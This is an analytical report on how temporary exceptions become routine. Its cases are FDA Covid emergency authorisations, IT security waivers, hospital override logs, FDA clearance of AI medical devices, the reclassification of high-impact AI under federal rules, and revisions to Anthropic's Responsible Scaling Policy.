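On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified the remaining Covid declarations and called emergency powers "temporary and targeted", as Respiratory Therapy reported. The device declarations end on 26 December 2026 and the one for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027. The declaration for tests will have lasted almost seven years, including more than three and a half after the public health emergency expired.

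Even then, some devices may stay on the market without having passed ordinary review. FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* explain that a manufacturer may keep selling its device if the agency has accepted an ordinary application for review by the end date and has not yet decided on it. This avoids sudden shortages, but a slow review would prolong the exception. The number of devices that fail ordinary review, pass it or leave the market in 2027 will be a better measure of the original decisions than the number authorised in 2020.

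### Whether ordinary review became weaker

The Covid record shows little sign that lower standards spread into ordinary review. The FDA authorised more than 900 further devices through its traditional routes as part of its pandemic response, so the emergency route did not simply replace them. Tests and drugs now need ordinary approval to stay on the market permanently. The ordinary standard for vaccines has tightened, since Kennedy has also demanded placebo-controlled trials. Cancer drug approvals now rest on weaker evidence, but that trend began well before 2020.

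There is more evidence that a habit carried over from one emergency to the next. In October 2022, during the mpox outbreak, the FDA published lists of laboratories that had notified it of their own mpox tests, and noted that it had not reviewed the laboratories' studies of those tests. Five months earlier, GAO had criticised the lack of a policy for unreviewed Covid tests. The agency had learned something, though, because the lists covered tests that laboratories had developed or modified themselves, not kits from any company that sent a notice.

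Emergency authorisation has remained available since the pandemic ended. According to HHS (2026), the health secretary allowed it in August 2025 for animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly, and in August 2026 for drugs to treat acute pain in casualties of attacks or combat. Each declaration covers a specific threat, so the two don't show that companies now use emergency authorisation to avoid ordinary review.

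None of this rules out a less visible change in what reviewers accept. To detect one, researchers would need to compare ordinary applications for similar products from before and after the pandemic, including trial size, length of follow-up and the number of requests for more data. Diagnostic tests would be a good place to start, because the same FDA division handled both emergency and ordinary applications.

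## Audits and access logs of computer security exceptions

Organisations make exceptions to their own computer security rules far more often than regulators issue emergency authorisations. The person who wants the exception usually works for the same organisation as the person who approves it, as at AI companies.

### How a temporary exception becomes permanent

Most formal security exceptions are waivers with an end date. Someone who cannot follow a rule submits a request naming the system, the rule and the reason. A risk owner, usually the manager whose department would bear the loss if something went wrong, decides whether to approve it. The security team normally asks for a compensating control, a substitute protection such as disconnecting the system from the internet. When the waiver expires, the department must comply with the rule or request a renewal.

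Suppose a company requires its staff to install critical patches, which fix dangerous software flaws, within 30 days. In January a patch arrives that would stop the payroll program from working. The program's supplier promises a compatible version by spring, so the payroll manager asks to leave the server unpatched for three months. The finance director signs as risk owner, and the security team sets the firewall to let only three computers reach the server.

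The supplier is late, and the director renews the exception in April. In July the new version is ready, but it costs $60,000 and nobody has budgeted for it. The director renews again, partly because six months have passed without trouble, which is normalisation of deviance on a small scale. By October the director has left, and a successor with 40 renewals to get through in an afternoon signs them all. The server has now missed a dozen patches instead of one. The firewall also lets in a contractor's laptop that someone added in May and forgot about.

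Each renewal can look sensible even to someone who calculates the expected loss. Suppose a break-in would cost $1 million, and its chance rises from 1% in the first quarter to 4% in the fourth as unpatched flaws accumulate. In October the successor compares a $60,000 upgrade with an expected loss of $40,000 over the next three months, and renews. If the risk stays at 4%, the same comparison will favour renewal every quarter. But the expected loss over a year at that risk is about $160,000, so the company should buy the upgrade. The company set the three-month limit to force a decision, but the limit led each signatory to compare the full price of the upgrade with only three months of risk.

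A company that counts only new exceptions would record one for this server in January and none afterwards. An auditor needs to know how old each exception is and how often managers have renewed it. The auditor should also check that the firewall still works as the form describes.

### Fixes and authorisations that run late

US government departments approve whole systems in a similar way. The *Management Assistance Report*, a 2017 review by the State Department's inspector general, explains that an official signs an authorisation to operate after a security assessment. Officials can attach conditions, such as a list of weaknesses to fix by certain dates, and are supposed to reassess the system periodically.

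When GAO audited the State Department in 2023, only 44% of the department's 494 information systems had an authorisation, GAO's Jennifer Franks told Federal News Network. That leaves about 277 without one. Some operating systems had reached end-of-life, when the maker stops issuing fixes, more than 13 years earlier, according to an audit passage quoted in FedScoop. The department's chief information officer blamed system owners, saying they were putting off the required steps because of "competing priorities", The Stack reported. Bureaus bought and ran much of their own equipment, so the officer had trouble making them comply.

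A system without an authorisation is worse documented than one with a waiver, because an official who signs a waiver has at least accepted the risk, whereas these systems simply kept running. The 44% figure doesn't separate systems whose authorisation had expired from systems that never had one, and one year's figure can't show whether the problem was getting worse.

They had long been unsatisfactory, though. The inspector general had called for a better process in 2017, and State OIG later warned in the title of a *Management Assistance Report*, which is not public, that the process "Requires Additional Attention". GAO made 15 recommendations in 2023, including valid authorisations and plans to fix weaknesses the department already knew about. In a later letter, GAO credited the department with significant action on most of the technical recommendations from a November 2024 report but asked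 for further steps.

Australia's national auditor, ANAO, found a milder version of the same problem in 2019 at My Health Record, the national system of online medical summaries. Outside assessors had made 31 security recommendations in 2015, and 11 were still open two years later. In 2019 the contractor that ran the system listed 74 security risks in a risk register, five of them "very high", but did not record how it planned to treat any of them. ANAO still judged the core system's protection largely appropriate, and the number of required security controls that were missing had fallen over time.

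Audits like these count what is open on a given day, which can make people look less punctual than they are. Suppose a company grants ten three-month exceptions a month, and its staff close eight of each ten when they fall due and never close the other two. After five years it has 30 exceptions that are still within their term and 114 that are overdue. About four in five of the open exceptions are overdue, although staff closed four in five of those that fell due. The closing rate better reflects how people behave, but because an attacker can use any flaw that is still open, the backlog is the better measure of danger.

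### Patches that skip testing

Rushing a patch may break a different rule from the one broken by postponing it. Technicians normally try a change on a copy of the system, get approval and install it at a quiet hour. For an emergency change, they install first and do some or all of the testing and paperwork afterwards.

Whether a company should make an exception to its testing rule or its patching deadline depends on which exception would cost less. Suppose installing a patch immediately would break 20 of a company's 1,000 servers, and two weeks of testing would cut that to two. If each failure costs $20,000, testing saves $360,000. If waiting two weeks carries a 2% chance of a $10 million break-in, the delay costs $200,000 on average, so the company should test first. If the chance is 5%, the delay costs $500,000 on average, so the company should install the patch immediately.

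AI has increased both the number of urgent patches and the risk of delaying them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that AI recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and a bug in Java. They also cite Google's warning that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it corrects. Publishing a patch can therefore put systems that haven't installed it at greater risk.

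Their Associated Press article followed a run of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, among others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching after the PHP alert, saying the patching had left some systems unable to "come back up" as expected. The NSA said the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows whether technicians had skipped any tests.

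The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, and traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Given that timing, haste in November can't explain Microsoft's outage. The outages show how much damage a faulty change can do, but they are poor evidence that emergency changes are crowding out ordinary testing.

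A rising share of emergency changes could be the right response to faster attackers. It would be more worrying if technicians stopped doing the postponed tests, or began sending patches for minor flaws through the emergency route. Change logs could show either problem if companies record how serious each flaw was and when the tests were done.

### Emergency overrides in hospitals

Hospital record systems limit which patients' files each employee may open, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger needs access within seconds and can't wait for an administrator. Many systems therefore have an override, often called "break the glass". The user gives a reason, the file opens, and the system logs the event. Users grant this exception to themselves, so nobody else reviews it unless someone reads the log.

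Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a log of access overrides and concluded that they were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large to audit, and many of the reasons recorded in it were preset or uninformative. Hystad (2014), in the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, cites Røstad's research at eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff used an override for 17% of record openings in one month. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* appears to describe the same research. It reports that about 45% of users had overridden the rules and had opened roughly half of 100,000 patients' records that way.

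These hospitals had an emergency override and a general override for legitimate work that the access rules hadn't foreseen. Staff used the emergency override in fewer than one in a thousand openings and the general override in nearly all the rest. Emergency use may have stayed rare because staff had another way to get routine work done.

Hystad found the same split at Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway. Staff there used overrides 33,577 times in two months of 2013, and only 180 were for emergencies. About 10,000 were for internal quality control, and 4,400 were to answer requests from public bodies, lawyers and insurers. Secretaries averaged 20 overrides each and senior doctors fewer than eight. The year before, the trust had adopted a new system meant to match access more closely to patients' treatment. Partly because staff found overriding tedious, the trust ended up giving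 them wider ordinary access than it had wanted, which reduces the number of overrides by loosening the ordinary rule.

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) covers a hospital in Porto that had a much tighter rule. The hospital was applying a Portuguese law that reserves genetic reports for specialists in genetics. From May 2009, anyone outside an approved group who tried to open one saw a warning and had to give a reason to continue. Over the next 44 months, people outside the group made 5,608 attempts. They went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up in 45%, though some who closed the window may have tried again.

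The warning hardly changed who was reading the reports. People outside the approved group made 84% of successful openings both in the 18 months before it appeared and afterwards. Of those who typed their own reason for overriding, about half wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether the law matches how hospitals work, and whether the approved list was out of date.

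| Records | Who may open them without an override | Overrides as a share of openings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Norwegian hospitals, one month | Staff whose role and department match the patient | 17% |
| Genetic reports in Porto, 2009–2012 | An approved group | 84% |
| My Health Record, Australia, March 2019 | Any registered provider treating the patient, unless the patient has restricted access | About 0.1% |

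Australia's figure is low in large part because its rules for ordinary access are permissive. By mid-2019 patients had put an access code on only about one record in a thousand, so staff rarely encountered a locked record. Monthly overrides still rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and OAIC, the Australian privacy regulator, counted 6,557 in 2022, or about 546 a month. Much of that growth may reflect an increase in the number of records, since in early 2019 the government began creating them for everyone who had not opted out.

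The emergency override is meant for opening records to which patients have restricted access, but ANAO found that only 8.2% of the Australian overrides involved such a record. The agency running the system asked providers to explain each override, but some never replied. Some of the replies it did receive pointed to possible breaches of the law, and at the time of the audit the agency had not passed any of them to the privacy regulator.

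### Carelessness or a rule that does not fit

A long list of overrides could mean that staff are careless or nosy, or that the ordinary rule prevents them from doing their jobs. The second explanation seems to mostly fit Norway and Porto, where many people used overrides and the reasons they gave were often ordinary tasks that somebody in the hospital had to do.

Stated reasons are weak evidence, however, because people get used to giving them. One of the three heaviest users in Porto cited urgency for 134 of 137 overrides. Another claimed to belong to the approved group, or to deserve to, all 131 times. These three users do not seem to have become more likely to override warnings with practice. One went ahead after 58% of warnings in both 2009–2010 and 2011–2012, and the other two users' rates changed by no more than three percentage points. Three people are too few to show whether habit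 makes overrides more common, but the same comparison for every user would be a good test.

In Australia, ignorance seems to be a bigger part of the problem. The OAIC surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had all used the override in 2022. Of the 222 that answered a question about whether they had used it, 65% said nobody there had. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs, and fewer than half trained staff in emergency access. Only 5% gave exclusively unauthorised reasons for their overrides, but organisations unaware that they had used the override are unlikely to know the reasons for its use.

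Better evidence would come from records that the user doesn't write. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, proposed matching each file access to a recorded reason, such as an appointment, and examining only the accesses without a match. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), this could explain more than 94% of accesses. The University of Michigan's health system logged over 4 million access records in one week, so at that rate up to 240,000 would still need review. Hystad describes a Norwegian pilot in which software searched 7.3 million look-ups for suspicious patterns and found 29 possible cases of snooping. That suggests snooping is rare, but such software can miss patterns its designers did not think of.

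*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a nonrandomised trial, found that an e-mail after a first unauthorised look-up was 95% effective at preventing another. If staff can stop that easily without patients suffering, they probably didn't need the files. But warnings can also deter useful work. In one survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least partly that the thought of being logged had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work.

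A hospital could test whether its access rule is the main problem by giving randomly chosen wards routine access to the records their staff most often open by override. The rule was the main problem if overrides there fall sharply and the remaining ones match recorded treatment, but not if staff keep opening the files of patients they have no connection with. Fewer overrides would also make snooping easier to catch. At Sørlandet, an improper look-up could go unnoticed among nearly 17,000 overrides a month, most of them apparently legitimate.

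## Official records on AI systems: medical-device clearances and federal waivers

Two public registers let outsiders count exceptions for AI. The FDA lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised and the review route each one took. US federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use and mark the uses that need special safeguards. Neither register records how long a company tested a general-purpose model before release, but both show what officials do when a lighter review route is available.

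### Clearing a device because it resembles another

The FDA's full review for medical devices, premarket approval, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Most devices that need any review get 510(k) clearance instead. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA can ask for laboratory measurements or tests on stored patient data, but the company does not have to try the device on patients first. De Novo classification covers low- and moderate-risk devices with no predicate.

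Congress created the 510(k) pathway in 1976, when it first required most devices to pass a review. The many devices already on sale could generally stay on the market, and it seemed unfair to demand years of trials from a rival selling nearly the same thing. But companies could later cite, as predicates, devices that had themselves been cleared because they resembled earlier ones. Suppose a program measures lung nodules with hand-written rules. A rival does the same with a small neural network and cites the older program as its predicate. A later product uses a far larger network, trained on different patients, and cites the rival. Nobody has to compare the newest product with the first, or show that any of the three improves patients' health. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they compared each damaged O-ring with the damage they had last accepted.

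The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in its 2011 report *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because nobody had systematically assessed the original predicates. The institute did not claim that the devices on sale were dangerous, and thought the available records were too poor to tell whether they were. It recommended replacing 510(k) with a new system for moderate-risk devices, but the FDA disagreed and kept the route.

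Nearly all AI devices on the FDA's list took the 510(k) route. The software company IntuitionLabs (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the list as of 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

The share of listed AI devices that went through clearance, the lighter route, has barely changed. A study described by RAPS (2025) found 877 clearances among the 903 devices listed up to August 2024, or 97%. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* later counted 1,195 among 1,247, or 96%. This stability is little evidence against erosion, because the share had almost no room to rise. Clearance was already the usual route for devices before the recent AI boom, so the list can help show what happens after an exception becomes normal,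 but not how it becomes normal.

A high share also doesn't prove that the FDA is lenient. 510(k) is legally intended for moderate-risk devices, and about three-quarters of the AI devices in the 2024 count were for radiology, where a doctor often reviews the same image the software analyzes. Requiring a large trial for every program that sharpens a scan would probably delay useful products for little gain in safety.

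### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls offer one way to study whether the missing trials matter. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no clinical validation, those tested on existing patient data, and those tested in a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

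Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, which include corrections as well as removals from the market. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

| Feature of the device | Odds of a recall, compared with other devices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No reported clinical validation | 2.8 times | 1.6 to 4.7 |
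| Made by a publicly traded company | 5.9 times | 2.4 to 14.6 |

These figures are adjusted for each other, for medical specialty, and for whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and almost 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch faster, and say the idea needs further study.

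That explanation fits the theory of commercial pressure, but the study didn't measure how quickly any company launched. Publicly traded companies tend to be larger, so their products may be in more hospitals, where users have more chances to find a fault. The type of product could matter too. In the study that RAPS describes, about a quarter of AI devices were physical machines with AI software. Big listed companies make many of the scanners, which can be recalled for hardware faults such as a loose part or an overheating cable. If scanners also tend to reach the market without clinical studies, they could produce both associations in the table. A better test would compare recalls per unit in use, separately for machines and for pure software.

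Problems with AI devices seem to surface early, though the comparison with other devices is doubtful. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. But the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices so recently that later recalls had not yet had time to happen. This makes recalls look quicker, just as it makes recent accelerated approvals look quick to convert. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues also found that 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, about 1.6% a year did so over the next two years, and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

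Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the FDA doesn't require them. He suggested that the agency could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had published no clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice. This would make 510(k) clearance close to a provisional approval, and judging by accelerated drug approvals, some of the evidence would probably arrive late.

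AdvaMed (2024), the main trade association, made the device industry's general defence before the study, in a May 2024 letter to a member of Congress. It pointed out that the FDA had been reviewing AI devices for more than 25 years and had authorised about 700. Experience does help reviewers, but more than half of the devices now on the list were added after the letter. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep pace, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The article also describes reports to the FDA about dozens of AI devices, including a heart monitor that allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats, though such reports don't establish that the AI was at fault.

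### What federal agencies must do before they use AI

The federal inventories are more useful for studying exceptions, because the rule behind them is new and gives agencies several ways to avoid its requirements. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US agencies, issued the rule in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Certain uses are presumed to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud.

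An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and a named official signs. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, and maintain suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to appeal where appropriate, and users and the public must have a way to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. The memo does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

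An agency that does not want to meet all these requirements has three lawful ways to avoid them:

| Way out | Who acts | Grounds | What the agency can skip | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiver** | The agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Compliance would raise overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations | The practices named in the waiver | Report to OMB within 30 days, and certification every year |
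| **Pilot exemption** | The chief AI officer certifies the pilot | The pilot is small and temporary | Every practice that is not "practicable" | Central tracking, but no maximum length |
| **Reclassification** | An "appropriate" official notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The AI is not a principal basis for a significant decision | All the practices | The chief AI officer may reverse it, but need not renew it |

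Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. A waiver takes more work than this kind of reclassification and usually gives less relief from the safeguards. It is also embarrassing, because the agency has to state that a safeguard gets in the way of its operations, while an official who reclassifies a system only has to say that the safeguards never applied.

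The grounds for a waiver are almost word for word the same as the Biden administration's March 2024 grounds, which FedScoop quotes in *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) nonetheless calls the new waiver standard more permissive. Langevin has a stronger case about the ordinary requirements. The new memo added the pilot exemption, dropped a duty to let people opt out of some AI decisions, and replaced a requirement to notify the public in plain language with looser wording about consultation. An agency that followed every rule in 2026 was therefore doing somewhat less than the 2024 rule required.

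### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies planned for waivers but hardly used them. In autumn 2025, FedScoop found about 20 compliance plans. All but three discussed waivers, but none reported approving one. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived the independent review, even though it had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would make a waiver unnecessary.

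Some agencies instead relabeled AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with the two deployed uses it had listed as high-impact, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA did the same with a records management system.

The deadline also led agencies to do the required work or withdraw systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It moved four others back to "pre-deployment" or retired them. The State Department retired a high-impact use that had been in a pilot, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped anything that fell short. When an agency gives up a working tool because it can't meet the rule, that is good evidence that the rule affects what agencies do, provided the tool actually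 goes out of use.

Other agencies kept systems running before meeting all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, nobody had completed the independent review. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement either. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) did not answer FedScoop or post an update. DHS had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay.

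Reclassification was more common than waivers in the government-wide inventory for 2025. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies put another 110 in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Agencies therefore decided that about one in five of these 555 uses did not need the safeguards.

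Almost half of those decisions seem to come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Without DHS, the proportion across the government falls to about one in seven. One of the 46 was a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find people to arrest or deport. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision.

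The share of uses that agencies labelled high-impact fell from about 16% in 2024, under the older categories, to 12% in 2025. Much of the fall comes from a change in reporting rather than erosion. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, because it began to include research projects, hardly any of which are high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share was about 14%. The number of high-impact uses rose from roughly 340 to 445.

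### Later inventories and disputes

DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes both lowered and raised impact ratings. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. DHS also downgraded a database that officers search when they screen visa applications, and explained that change in writing. The Transportation Security Administration raised one of its tools to high-impact.

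Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which exempts it from most of the requirements, though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also removed the reader's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE did not explain the change, which may reflect a real cut in how widely officers use the reader. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, though the January inventory listed it as "pre-deployment". Unless somebody checks, relisting a tool as "pre-deployment", as Veterans Affairs did, is therefore weak evidence that staff have stopped using it.

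The update also listed two high-impact ICE systems as retired. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other had screened job applicants' résumés since January. ICE gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the new requirements were the cause.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general disputed how managers had classified a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the pilot missing from the agency's inventory. Managers said it was not high-impact, even though it could flag a loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. Few other labels have had this kind of outside check, so it's not clear how many would change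 if they did.

Reclassifying hiring AI may soon become easier. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) in August. OPM believes agencies have been too cautious and wants AI to help speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average by its count. It advises that several common uses, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact under certain conditions, and even software that ranks applicants can qualify. The memo also includes model wording for officials to adapt.

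The written conditions require an official to review the whole application, reach an independent conclusion and justify it from the applicant's documents. If officials merely approve what the AI suggests, the use counts as high-impact. But an official who follows these conditions loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Reading 300 applications for ten minutes each takes 50 hours, while skimming 300 AI summaries for a minute each takes five. An agency under pressure to hire faster has a reason to skim, and the use will not automatically be relabeled high-impact when its officials start doing so.

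Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that clear instructions were generally a step forward. But he objected that an AI recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job without triggering any of the safeguards. OPM answers that existing rules on privacy, veterans' preference and the validation of hiring tests still apply.

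### Why there are so few waivers

A count of one waiver could mean that agencies complied with the rule. Many uses at Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the government's high-impact systems, probably did comply, though a completed form is little evidence of good testing. The count could also mean that officials who wanted relief found reclassification easier. The 110 reclassified uses are consistent with that, as is the timing of the changes at Energy and the EPA, which came close to the date when the label began to have consequences. Some agencies, such as the State Department with its unauthorised computer systems, carried on without finishing the work or asking for a waiver. For the uses at NASA and the EPA that were still missing some safeguards, a waiver would have been more transparent.

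Many of the reclassifications may be correct. A program that files records or drafts a laboratory's e-mails is not normally the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The presumed categories are deliberately broad, so some uses should be removed when officials look at them closely. Many officials will first do so at the deadline, so changes in April do not by themselves show bad faith. Spending weeks on an impact assessment for an e-mail assistant would leave less time for the systems that identify suspects or help diagnose cancer.

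The phrase "principal basis" is hard to apply in borderline cases because a person nearly always stands between the AI's output and the final decision. Under OMB's memo, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, yet agencies often justify their exclusions by describing the AI as a support tool. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That test would cover more harmless uses, but it would give officials less room to argue that a risky use is exempt.

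The inventories can't yet show whether reclassification is growing, because the categories changed between 2024 and 2025 and only one compliance deadline has passed. But OMB could check the existing cases. It could draw a random sample of the 110 reclassified uses, mix them with uses that agencies kept as high-impact, and ask reviewers who don't know the official labels to classify them all from descriptions of how staff actually use each tool. If the reviewers mostly agreed with the agencies, the low number of waivers would be reassuring. If they put many of the 110 back in the high-impact group, reclassification would be exempting uses as a waiver does, but without the annual check.

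## Exception clauses in company frameworks and AI law

A federal agency that reclassifies an AI system must justify the decision under a rule someone else wrote, but an AI company can rewrite its own framework. Such a rewrite would not appear in a count of exceptions. An exception can also remain in a framework for years without anyone using it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for telling these possibilities apart. The company has published nine versions since September 2023. The newest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and includes a log of changes.

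### Anthropic's escape clause, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. But the policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, traces the clause's history. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help with the defence.

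Version 2.0, released in October 2024, broadened the clause. The 2023 version required a bad actor, but now Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

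Anthropic apparently never used either clause. When it replaced them in February 2026, it wrote that it feared a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, but that this had not yet happened.

The ordinary requirements changed more than you would expect from the record of exceptions. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four areas where it fell short of the full letter of the rules. Its latest tests finished three days late. It changed one set of tests without updating the policy, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic responded in three of the four areas partly by changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months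 to six.

A three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic argued plausibly that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also judged that none of the lapses had made its models much riskier. Still, someone comparing only the two texts would have seen the longer interval without learning that the company had missed the shorter one, which Anthropic reported in its own review.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk. This may be right, but Anthropic made the requirement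 easier to meet in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

The second series of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could supply immediately. It said that Anthropic would then "act promptly" to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels until the required safeguards were in place. This resembles a provisional approval, but without a fixed deadline.

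### The pause commitment disappears

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and rewrote the whole policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the more demanding measures are now industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

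| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic cannot keep risk acceptable** | An implied duty to pause | No general duty to pause |
| **Rivals have weaker safeguards** | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards in the first place |
| **Security against theft by states** | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry |
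| **A model can do an entry-level researcher's job** | Anthropic must show in writing how it has made the risks acceptable | No such threshold |
| **Public reporting** | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including ASL-3. But Williams and Freund point out that the starting point for future protections has moved. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker requirements and will tighten them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Competitive pressure used to be grounds for an exception and is now assumed by default.

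An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still have to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its protections match theirs |
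| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or hard to judge | No required delay |

When the evidence is uncertain, Anthropic can usually go ahead, because both duties to delay require strong or clear evidence. Suppose four rivals are close, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that its safeguards are strong. All four would be able to do so only 41% of the time. A single careless or secretive rival would release Anthropic from the duty to match the others.

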